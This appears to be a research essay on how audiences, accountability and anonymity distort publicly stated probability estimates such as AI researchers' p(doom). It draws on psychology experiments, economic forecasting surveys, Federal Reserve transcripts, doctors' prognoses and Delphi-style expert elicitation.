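Researchers have repeated the basic finding many times, mostly with students and made-up audiences. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021) extended the work to large audiences. In *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025), 70 Chinese students described one person by typing and another face to face, and their descriptions and memories again followed the listener's attitude. Their descriptions were more negative when they typed. The paper attributes this to the "visual anonymity" of online communication, but the students had met the listener beforehand.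 Face to face, the listener could also nod or frown, and the students expected to rate each other afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of hiding a person's identity.

People's memory of the evidence can be distorted without distorting their judgment. Echterhoff and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Todorov in which some participants were explicitly told to write what suited the audience. Their memories still shifted, but their impressions of the person they were describing did not. A researcher who knows that "low single digits" was a diplomatic answer may therefore remember the reassuring evidence better without lowering their own estimate.

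The experiments also mostly involve describing a stranger. Manis (1974) came closer to p(doom) by studying people who passed on arguments about an issue to a listener with known views. Cognitive dissonance is an older explanation for why people come to believe what they say. Arguing against their own opinion makes them uncomfortable, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the opinion. Sleegers (2024) discusses a test of this theory across many laboratories that did not replicate the expected result. This does not refute the saying-is-believing experiments, which depend on trust in the audience rather than on discomfort, but it is a reason for caution about findings from small groups of students.

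### How a public number could become the private one

The simple model of shading described earlier can show what would happen if public statements changed private estimates. Suppose a researcher privately puts the risk at 30%, faces an audience that favors 5%, and gives honesty and approval equal weight. Suppose also that the private estimate moves halfway towards each number the researcher states in public. This halfway rule is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the effect for probabilities of catastrophe.

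The researcher first says 17.5% in public, and the private estimate then falls to about 24%. After three public statements, the private estimate is about 15.5%, and the fourth public number is about 10%. An anonymous survey taken just before the fourth statement would therefore show an audience effect of only about five percentage points, even though the public number is almost 20 points below the researcher's original private estimate. Comparing anonymous and named answers from people who have discussed their p(doom) for years could greatly underestimate the audience's influence.

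The change would not necessarily make the estimate worse. A colleague's opinion can be good evidence, and taking it into account may improve a researcher's estimate. But the researcher in this example would move towards 5% after hearing only their own public statements.

### Answering for accuracy or for reasoning

Psychologists have also varied what forecasters are held accountable for. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month experiment with 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The volunteers could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

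Some volunteers were accountable only for their accuracy, which Chang and colleagues call outcome accountability. Others were accountable for how they reached their forecasts (process accountability), and a hybrid group was accountable equally for both. Half of the process score came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from ratings that forecasters outside the experiment gave to the volunteers' written explanations.

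Chang and colleagues scored each group's average forecast using a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for every possible answer. Scores run from 0 (best) to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

| What the forecasters answered for | Score of the average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |
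| Nothing | 0.41 |

The advantage of being accountable for accuracy rather than reasoning grew during the tournament, though it was smaller for individuals than for the averaged forecasts. The comparison with people who had no accountability is less reliable, because Chang and colleagues did not assign them at random from the same pool of volunteers. The people without accountability also received no training, but this probably mattered little, since training made no clear difference among people accountable for accuracy. Their lack of feedback is a more serious problem, because some of their disadvantage may have come from not learning how their forecasts had turned out.

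People who give a p(doom) in public are judged mainly on their reasoning, because nobody can check the number in time. In the tournament, forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning (the process group) wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of encounters with these explanations, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. The average improvement per change was the same for both groups. If this carries over to extinction risk, a researcher who has learned to defend a p(doom) well in interviews may persuade more listeners without having a better estimate.

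The results support scoring forecasts where possible. They don't show that named forecasts are more accurate than anonymous ones, because the experiment did not vary whether forecasters were named.

### From students' opinions to experts' probabilities

Students in a short experiment risk little more than an awkward conversation, whereas an AI researcher may risk a job. Studies of professionals suggest that accountability also affects experts, with good or bad results. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what the people they answered to would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which accountability improved professional regulators' judgment. They recalled information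 accurately and did not give too much weight to what they had heard last.

The size of the shift in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues doesn't carry over to p(doom), because a fifth of a seven-point scale is not equivalent to 20 percentage points. Someone who rates a policy 5 instead of 6 has hardly lied, but a researcher who believes 30% and says 10% may feel that they have. A researcher with only a vague sense of the risk, though, could say 10% to one audience and 20% to another without feeling dishonest.

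Researchers also differ in how committed they are to a number. The theory Tetlock and colleagues tested predicts that people who have often stated a p(doom) will defend it, while people without a settled position will move towards their audience's views if they know them. Most AI researchers have probably never had to defend an estimate in public, so audiences may affect them more than they affect the well-known figures who appear in tables of p(doom).

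The experiments usually give each participant one listener, while a podcast can reach a researcher's employer, colleagues and critics at once. Green (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied people who answered to audiences with conflicting demands. Some of their strategies took little thought, such as passing the decision to somebody else, putting it off or leaving the situation, while others involved working out a complex compromise. A researcher under such pressure might decline to give a p(doom) at all.

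## Named and anonymous forecasts in economics, central banking and medicine

Economists, central bankers and doctors make predictions at work, so an unwelcome estimate can hurt them more than it would hurt a student in a laboratory. Economists forecast growth for surveys that print their names and for surveys that do not. In 1993 the officials who set US interest rates learned that the public would be able to read what they had said in private meetings. Doctors have told researchers how long they expected a patient to live and what estimate they would give the patient. Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so any differences could have explanations other than the audience.

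### Older economists with bolder forecasts

At the end of each year, *Business Week* printed economists' forecasts for the next year under their names. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used these forecasts to test whether economists were trying only to be accurate. If they were, the distance between their forecasts and the average should not depend on their age. A forecaster who wants a reputation might gamble on unusual predictions when young and turn cautious once known, or might stay close to the average until established and then take risks.

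Lamont found the second pattern in data covering 118 economists and 15 computer models from 1971 to 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). With every ten years of additional experience, an economist's growth forecast was 0.22 percentage points further from the average, in a period when growth was often only 2% or 3%. The bolder forecasts were also less accurate.

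Age itself was probably not the cause, since economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while the forecasts of 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names became much more extreme. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, argued that owners want publicity more than employees do, and that a good prediction helps a forecaster more than a bad one hurts. But founders may also have left colleagues who would have talked them out of odd forecasts. Forecasters who had learned how good they were may also have used bold forecasts to signal confidence, as reputational theory predicts.

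*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) shows how publicity alone could spread forecasts out. Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 4%, and that those who are right share the press attention equally. If everyone predicts 2%, each can expect 0.4% of the attention. The first to switch to 4% would have a 10% chance of getting all of it. People therefore keep switching until 40 of them predict 2% and 10 predict 4%, when each can expect 1%. Someone reading a survey of these forecasts would think the forecasters disagreed widely, even though they all hold the same beliefs about growth.

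To test the theory, Laster and colleagues compared forecasters whose employers had different uses for publicity. They analyzed 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms made for Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that prints forecasters' names and holds an annual dinner for the most accurate one. Forecasts from independent consultants, who gain most from being in the news, differed from the newsletter's average forecast by an average of 0.82 percentage points. The average difference was 0.37 points for economists at industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for internal planning. Banks and securities firms fell in between.

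Consultants made the largest errors, possibly because they had worse information. But the newsletter's average forecast was available to all of them, and it was more accurate over the whole period than 37 of the 38 firms with long records, so a consultant who wanted only accuracy could have copied it. Overconfidence could explain why they didn't, but only if it was more common among consultants than among corporate economists.

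Publicity made these forecasts more extreme, but not consistently higher or lower. A forecaster's type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in distance from the average, but less than 1% of the variation in direction. However, Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Ito in which exchange rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's firm. Laster and colleagues did not group firms by how much they gain from economic growth, so they could have missed a similar bias.

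### The same test without names

If publicity makes experienced forecasters bolder, the pattern Lamont found should weaken in a survey that withholds names. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (1997) repeated the test on the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark argued from a methodological difference between the two surveys to a more general theory that could explain both sets of results.

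Anonymity could explain that difference, but the two surveys also had different panels. Much of Lamont's result came from 11 founders, so a survey with few founders might find no effect of experience even if it published every forecaster's name.

The Philadelphia survey is also not strictly anonymous. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* notes that each forecaster has a permanent code number, so researchers can follow individuals over time. The answers are therefore confidential at best under the Brandeis definitions.

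A more serious problem is that forecasters often send anonymous surveys a forecast they already have. The European Central Bank, which runs a similar survey, has twice asked its panel whether they make a new forecast for it or send their latest existing one. Gemmi and Valchev report that in 2008 more than 90% said they sent their latest one, and in 2013 more than 80% did. Those forecasts may not have been published, since a bank's economists also make forecasts for internal use. But if they usually were, withholding names can have little effect on the numbers. Gemmi and Valchev also report that forecasters overreact to new information about equally in the Philadelphia survey and in a Blue Chip survey that prints names.

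If most people send the same forecast to both kinds of survey, anonymity probably doesn't explain why Stark and Lamont got different results, and the difference in panels is the better explanation. But the European answers came from different forecasters, more than a decade after Stark's study.

The spread of the forecasts doesn't settle the matter either. If economists exaggerate to attract publicity, their forecasts should be closer together when nobody prints their names. Marinovic and colleagues found a wider spread in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in a named one, which suggests that publicity makes economists conform, although differences between the panels could explain the result. Yet they also estimated that economists in the named Business Week survey from 1972 to 2004 gave their private information about twice the weight that honest forecasting would require. This suggests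 that publicity makes economists exaggerate, but overconfidence could have the same effect. Marinovic and colleagues suggest looking for individuals who took part in both surveys, which would at least remove the differences between panels.

Federal Reserve staff forecast many of the same quantities as the Philadelphia panel, but no client sees their forecasts, which the Fed uses internally and releases only after five years. Gemmi and Valchev tested how well each group used the previous quarter's average from the Philadelphia survey. The panel gave that average too little weight for every quantity tested, as people would if they wanted to stand out, while the staff mostly did not. But the staff work as one team with a large research department, so they may use public information better because they are better at forecasting, not because they lack an audience.

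All of these comparisons use forecasts of a single number, such as 2.5% growth. The Philadelphia and European surveys also collect density forecasts, in which economists assign probabilities to a range of outcomes (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). Those would be closer to a p(doom), but they still concern events that happen every quarter, so a forecaster's record soon shows how good the probabilities were.

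### When the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members when every seat is full, made up of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was putting pressure on the Fed, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same for future meetings.

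Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew outsiders would read their words. The members were never anonymous to each other, so only the outside audience changed. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Votes reveal little about this, because they were nearly always unanimous or close to it. Ellen Meade instead read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded 1,205 statements by whether the speaker agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Members disagreed aloud far more often than they voted against the proposal. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman after 1993, and concluded that publication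 had altered their incentives to dissent. A column on VoxEU describes a related change in style, from frequent off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions to prepared statements.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) also expected transparency to have a benefit. Members who know that outsiders will judge their expertise have a reason to prepare better as well as a reason to avoid standing out. To look for both effects, Hansen and colleagues analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others reacted.

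They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it for the 19 people who were members at the time. In the first part of the meeting, the average member used about eleven numbers after the change, up from about seven, an increase of 53%. Members also spoke about 10% more words, though that estimate is less certain. In the second part, members spoke at greater length and used more numbers, but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions.

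These averages could mislead because the economy and the topics that members had to discuss changed between the two periods. The Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues make the same objection to earlier studies that only compared averages before and after.

The study compared newer members with more experienced ones to separate the effect of publication from that of other changes, such as a recession or a change in editing, which should affect all members. Newer members have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them because their reputations are less settled. If publication affects behavior through reputation, it should therefore change newer members' behavior more. This method can't measure any effect publication had on all members equally.

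Newer members did react more strongly. When presenting their views of the economy, they increased their use of numbers and their range of topics relative to their senior colleagues. When reacting to Greenspan's proposal, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less of the language that usually accompanied dissent. Publication apparently made them both better prepared and more conformist within the same meeting.

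To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics carried over into what others later discussed. They found that newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan, and concluded that the gain from preparation was probably at least as important as the loss from conformity. But members can take up a colleague's topic without learning anything true from it, and the measure doesn't show whether the committee made better decisions.

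Some of the missing dissent may have moved to private conversations before the meetings. The economist Laurence Meyer, who joined the Fed's board in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A governor who objected then would have had less need to do so on the record. This can't be the whole explanation, because the results are stronger among the regional presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk with him privately.

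Members evidently still spoke with future readers in mind when the transcripts were to be published after a five-year delay. Someone who collects p(doom) estimates and promises to publish the names only in 2031 should therefore not treat the answers as private. Members' colleagues were also an audience that mattered. Years before the transcripts became public, a former president of the St. Louis Fed remarked that a young president with a career to think about "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". Junior staff at an AI company may likewise hold back in an internal meeting, even if no journalist will ever hear about it.

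### What doctors expect and what they tell the patient

The most direct comparison of a private estimate with a communicated one comes from medicine. For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (2001), the physicians Elizabeth Lamont and Nicholas Christakis asked doctors about roughly 300 cancer patients they had just referred to hospices in Chicago. For each patient, the doctor estimated how long the person would live, then said what estimate they would give if the patient or family insisted on one. The researchers later recorded when the patients died.

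The median survival that doctors expected was about 75 days, and the median they would have told patients was about 90 days. The patients' actual median survival was about 26 days. The doctors' private estimate was therefore already almost 50 days too long, and the 15 days they would have added when speaking to patients made up less than a quarter of the total error.

The doctors' answers varied more than the medians show. Doctors would have given their own estimate to a little over a third of patients, refused to give a figure to almost a quarter even when pressed, and given a different figure to the remaining 40% or so. About 70% of these altered estimates were longer than the doctor's own. The rest were shorter, so roughly one patient in eight would have heard a worse outlook than the doctor believed. Adjustments can therefore go in both directions, even when most people would guess that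 the audience wants good news.

An AI researcher may resemble any of these professionals, depending on the audience. A company leader who fears causing panic is like the doctor and may give the public a reassuring number. A junior employee who disagrees with the chief executive is more like a new member of the Fed's committee and may repeat the leadership's view, which could be alarming or calm. An independent commentator who earns a living from speaking invitations has the incentives of an economist with a consulting firm and may depart from the usual estimate in either direction. We therefore can't tell whether to adjust an estimate up or down just from knowing that it is public.

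An AI study could copy the doctors' interview almost unchanged. Each researcher would state a probability of catastrophe, then say what number they would give to a journalist on the record, to their manager and to a legislator. They would answer every question on the same day, for the same outcome, deadline and conditions, so selection, wording and date could not explain a gap between their answers. Refusals would also be informative, because the interviewers would know the private estimates of people who would not give one publicly.

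Such a study would also need fewer people. Detecting a drop from 47% to 37% between separate groups takes about 380 people per group. Suppose instead that everyone answers both ways, and that 12% give a probability of at least 10% in private but less in public, while 2% do the reverse. The net drop is still ten percentage points, but about 110 people in total would be enough to detect it with the same reliability, because each person's public answer is compared with their own private one.

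The method shares weaknesses with the doctors' study. Doctors reported what they would say rather than what they said, and people may predict their own frankness badly. Asking for both numbers in a row also makes the purpose obvious, so a researcher who is proud of being candid might give the same number twice, and one who wants to show tact might invent a difference. Researchers with a public p(doom) offer a partial check, because the number they say they would give a journalist can be compared with the one they recently gave.

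Each doctor told an interviewer the "private" estimate, so it was confidential but not anonymous. An AI study could improve on this by collecting both estimates on a web form that records no identity, since it needs to link the two answers only to each other. It could not compare the estimates with the outcome, as Lamont and Christakis did within months, when they found that even the doctors' candid estimates were much too optimistic.

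## Anonymity in Delphi panels and other expert elicitation procedures

Junior members of the Federal Reserve's committee had reason to hold back in front of senior colleagues even before anyone expected outsiders to read the transcripts. Delphi, the best-known procedure for collecting expert estimates, tries to remove that reason by letting panel members see one another's answers but not who gave them.

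Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, began developing the Delphi method in the early 1950s. According to the handbook chapter *Delphi* (2016), they had first looked for the best way to combine horse-racing experts' forecasts, which anyone could check within a day. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then described a series of questionnaires meant to produce the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

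In the version of Delphi that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) set out in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, experts answer four questionnaires in turn. Suppose eight experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 60%. The organizer tells everyone the median, 7.5%, and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, 3.5% to 22.5%. The four experts outside that range may defend their answers or reconsider them. The panel reads their arguments, without names, and answers again. After the last round, the organizer usually takes the median as the panel's answer, even if the members still disagree.

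Dalkey (1968) explains in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that panelists' opinions go back to the group without names. If the organizer knows who wrote each answer, the answers are confidential rather than anonymous.

### What the hidden names were for

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) attributes three kinds of error to ordinary meetings. The person who talks most has a large influence on the result, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the interests of the members or the group rather than helping to answer the question. People also give in to pressure to conform.

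Delphi uses a separate remedy for each of three problems with group discussion: dominant individuals, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform. Hiding names reduces the influence of dominant individuals, and sending out summaries cuts irrelevant talk. Using the median as the panel's answer reduces pressure to conform, because dissenters don't have to agree with anyone for the panel to reach an answer. On a panel about p(doom), hiding names would therefore mainly keep a famous researcher's 50% from influencing the panel more than a doctoral student's 5%.

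Dalkey tested the Delphi method on students with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students discussed half of 20 questions face to face and answered the other half by questionnaire, in separate cubicles, over four rounds. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion answer was closer on seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, although the questionnaires did better on a rank-based test.

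Another experiment tested both kinds of contact on the same 23 people. They answered 20 questions alone, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised. Then they talked in groups of two or three and revised again. The summary made the group's median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell in which students forecast economic indicators. When groups that had used Delphi met in person afterwards, seven of their nine forecasts got worse. But groups that had been free to communicate from the start improved on six of nine when they met. Nine forecasts are too few to show that meeting in person generally makes forecasts worse.

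### What the accuracy record says about names

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties.

Delphi's 12 wins over simple averages are almost no evidence about the effect of anonymity. People who estimate alone don't learn their colleagues' names either, so any advantage must come from seeing a summary and answering again. Anonymity differs only in the eight comparisons with ordinary meetings, and several other things differ there too. Delphi panelists write instead of talking, they get several attempts, and the organizer computes their joint answer, whereas a meeting often has to agree on one.

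Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique, in which people write down their ideas alone, discuss them openly and then vote or estimate in private. If hiding names during the exchange were the main source of Delphi's accuracy, we would expect it to do better than a procedure in which people know who said what. The evidence is indirect because the two procedures also differ in other ways.

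An organizer could isolate the effect of names by running two panels with the same questions, rounds and feedback, and attaching names to the estimates in only one of them. Such experiments seem to be rare. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied Rowe and Wright's paper in the journal, noted that few studies had tested the method's validity, and that these often left out important details of how the panels worked.

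Even a good laboratory experiment with students might underestimate how much anonymity changes reported p(doom), because participants have no reason to hide their guesses about topics such as telephones in Africa.

### Sackman's objection

Harold Sackman was a psychologist at RAND, which had invented Delphi. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. One of his complaints was that anonymity leaves nobody responsible for the result. The director can claim only to have reported the panel's views, each panelist can blame the others, and the client can claim to have had no part in it. Sackman suspected that this protection encouraged snap judgments. He recalled a panel of seven that, after four rounds, wrongly predicted that Adlai Stevenson would beat Dwight Eisenhower in the 1952 presidential election.

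Sackman also pointed out that experts have an interest in making their own field look important, and that readers cannot allow for this if they don't know who the experts are. A reader who learns that a panel put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% would want to know whether its members were safety researchers, company employees or academics with no stake in the question.

Dalkey had described the same feature as an advantage five years earlier. He thought anonymity and a group answer freed panelists from their inhibitions by letting them share the responsibility. Both may be right, because anonymity can weaken the motive for accuracy as well as the pressure to please. Which effect is larger probably depends on the question. Panelists have little reason to feel inhibited when estimating the number of telephones in Africa, so carelessness is the bigger danger. Anonymity is more useful for p(doom),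 because many panelists have a reason to shade their answers.

Organizers can also get panelists to take care without publishing who said what, by asking for written reasons and privately scoring each person on questions whose answers will soon be known. The forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues studied shows that scoring can hold people accountable for accuracy.

Delphi panels typically ask only the outliers for reasons, a practice Sackman also criticized. This gives outliers an incentive to conform, even if nobody knows who has conformed, because it saves them work. In the invented panel, the expert who said 60% could avoid writing a defense by moving to 20%, while the experts who said 5% and 10% had nothing to explain. Asking every panelist for a reason would remove this incentive.

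### Who sees what in other procedures

Other procedures differ in what they hide and from whom. The IDEA protocol, named for its steps of investigating, discussing, estimating and aggregating, is a modified Delphi. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, each expert first works alone, studying the question and writing down an estimate and a reason. The group then discusses its disagreements. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate, again alone, and the organizer combines these mathematically. Experts don't have to agree with the group or change their estimates. An expert who kept quiet while a senior colleague called high estimates silly can still give a high one, such as 30%, in the second round.

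The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed, also begins with private judgments. The experts then discuss them openly with a facilitator and try to agree on one probability distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational outsider who had listened to the whole discussion might reasonably conclude, so the experts can compromise without pretending that each of them believes the result. However, the result is no longer an average of private probabilities, and junior experts can't give a final estimate in private after the discussion.

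Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions, whose answers the organizer knows or will soon know. Experts answer these along with the questions of interest, giving a range for each. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer on only four out of ten test questions gets little or no weight in the combined estimate. Reports usually name the experts and include their individual answers, but don't show who gave which answer.

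| Procedure | Do panelists know who gave which estimate? | Where the final estimate comes from | What readers usually learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | No | Private answers after several rounds of feedback without names | The group's answer, sometimes with a list of members |
| IDEA | Often, because people defend their estimates in discussion | Private answers after the discussion | The combined estimate, sometimes with individual answers under code numbers |
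| Sheffield | Yes, once the open discussion begins | A distribution the group agrees on | The agreed distribution and often the members' names |
| Cooke's classical model | Not necessarily, because experts answer separately | Individual answers, weighted by performance on test questions | The members' names and their answers, without the link between them |

Cooke's approach comes closest to answering Sackman's criticism. Readers can judge whether the panel was qualified, careless experts lose influence, and no employer can look up an employee's estimate. But the test can reward accuracy only on questions with known answers. A panelist could show that they can give sound probabilities, earn a large weight, and still shade their estimate of extinction risk because an audience cares about the answer.

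### Panels on AI risk

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, with subjects from health care to manufacturing. In the autumn of 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a much larger panel on AI risk, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. For each risk they knew about, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

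The panel put the average chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if organizations and governments took no further measures specific to AI. This figure is not a p(doom), because a catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

Between rounds, panelists saw charts of the group's answers and one another's comments, with no names attached. Saeri and colleagues list many panelists as co-authors and thank dozens more by name, while others chose to stay anonymous. Readers can learn who most of the members were but not what any of them answered, much as in Cooke's model. The survey software filled in each person's earlier answers in each new round, so someone must have been able to link a panelist's answers over time. The answers were confidential among the organizers and anonymous only to the other panelists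 and the public.

The paper argues that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only aggregate results limited the influence of individual interests. Aggregation does help, because one person among hundreds can barely move an average. Anonymity is a weaker safeguard because it protects a company employee who gives a reassuring answer for the company's sake as much as one who wants to give an alarming answer.

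The comments do not support Sackman's fear that Delphi would suppress argument. One panelist dismissed other people's explanation of bias in AI systems as "a mere hand-waving argument", and another complained that colleagues ignored users' role in producing toxic content. Anonymity might have made it easier to be this blunt, but the study had no named panel for comparison.

The feedback's effect on the estimates is harder to determine. The main text describes the panel's judgments but doesn't show how far they moved between rounds, though the data are public. The pre-filled answers saved effort but also made it easy to leave a number unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If people who disagree with a panel are more likely to drop out, the remaining answers move closer together even if nobody changes their mind.

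A smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), did publish individual estimates from before and after a discussion. It used the IDEA protocol to ask cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals create malware. The experts knew that the criminals' chance of success without AI was 25%. For each of five increasingly hard hacking puzzles, they estimated the chance of success with an AI that could solve it. They had seven and a half minutes to read and enter a first estimate in a shared spreadsheet, five minutes to see and discuss one another's estimates, and two and a half to revise.

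The experts worked in two separate groups. On the first four puzzles, each group's range of estimates narrowed after discussion, except in one case where everyone already agreed. On the first puzzle, one group's range went from 27–35% to 28–29%. In the other group, one expert went from 75% to 30%, close to the 25.5% that both colleagues finally gave.

On the fourth puzzle, the experts within each group moved closer together after discussion, but the two groups moved further apart. The three experts in one group gave estimates of 40–60% before the discussion and 55–60% after it. The two remaining experts in the other group went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. A client who had hired only one group would have received a fairly united answer of either 58% or 33%.

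Either persuasion or social pressure could explain this. One group discussed how much a capable AI would help criminals with few technical skills, while the other stressed that real attacks are messier than puzzles. The 75% may also have come from a misunderstanding that the discussion cleared up, or members may simply have herded towards the numbers in the spreadsheet. Because both groups talked openly, the study cannot show whether hiding names would have left the members further apart.

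Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, later gave nine experts much more time. Each made about 50 sets of estimates for a ransomware attack, with reasons, before an online workshop and again afterwards. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a number three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Having to discuss estimates with colleagues does not seem to prevent careless answers either, although fatigue from answering 50 questions per round could be to blame.

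The Millennium Project, a network of futurists, uses a version of the Delphi method called Real-Time Delphi, in which participants can see others' reasoning without names. Its *Future AI* (2026) reports that 335 people from 65 countries took part in a Real-Time Delphi on how to govern artificial general intelligence. The project lists participants in an appendix to its *Phase 2 AGI Governance Research* (2024). The questions were mainly about rules and institutions, so the study offers no probabilities to compare with p(doom) estimates.

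### When panelists can guess who is speaking

Anonymous responses still show the writer's style and opinions. Written reasons are useful because they contain specific knowledge, but that knowledge can also identify the writer. One comment that Saeri and colleagues published mentions the writer's "research in AI fairness and safety", which identifies nobody among 272 experts but might in a group of nine. Sometimes an estimate alone is enough to identify someone. If Roman Yampolskiy joined a Delphi panel and repeated his public figure of 99.99%, the other members would probably know it was his.

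Readers may be able to identify the members of a small panel even when code numbers replace their names. The malware study names nine participants in its acknowledgments and prints the estimates of seven numbered experts, several with reasons in their own words. One expert admits to being unable to solve a puzzle within four hours. A colleague who knows the participants might guess who wrote that and then know which other answers came from the same person. Malware estimates are unlikely to embarrass anyone, but a similar appendix of extinction estimates from employees of AI companies could.

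An organizer can paraphrase the comments to disguise who wrote them. For one part of the feedback, Saeri and colleagues used AI to summarize the comments but also let panelists open the originals. A summary alone would have protected the writers better, but it would have left out detail, and panelists could not have checked that it was fair. The OTexts textbook chapter *The Delphi method* notes that because the experts never meet, the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information. A facilitator with strong views about AI risk could leave out the best argument on one side without any panelist noticing.

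The facilitator is also an audience, as Rob Bensinger was for the people who answered his survey. A panelist who hopes for a grant or a job from the organization running the study has the same reason to please it in every round. Hiding names from colleagues removes the pressure that Dalkey worried about, but the pressure to please the organization remains unless the people who read the estimates also can't tell who gave them.

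## What happens to estimates when forecasters see one another's numbers

A Delphi panel hides its members' names but not their numbers, so a panelist who wrote 30% may move to 15% after learning that the median is 7.5%. *A normative theory of luck* describes two reasons for such a move in a passage on how crowds go wrong. People may think that others have better information, which it calls informational influence, or they may feel uncomfortable going against the crowd, which it calls normative influence. Informational influence changes the panelist's private probability as well as the reported one, while normative influence may change only the reported one.

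When a panelist's estimate moves toward a colleague's, nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the panelist learned something or copied the colleague. A colleague who describes an experiment the panelist had never heard of gives them something to reason about. If the colleague only says "5%", the panelist may copy part of that number, and their own estimate then adds less to what the group already knew.

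### How many independent forecasts a crowd is worth

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose n forecasters make errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m forecasters whose errors are unrelated, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

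m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 50 forecasters' errors correlate at 0.3, the group is equivalent to about three independent forecasters (50/15.7). Adding more people barely helps, since even 1,000 would be equivalent to only 3.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 helps much more, making the original 50 equivalent to 8.5.

Nobody can measure ρ for p(doom), because that would require knowing the forecasters' errors. Copying is one source of correlation, but people who have read the same books and worked for the same few organizations can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's estimates.

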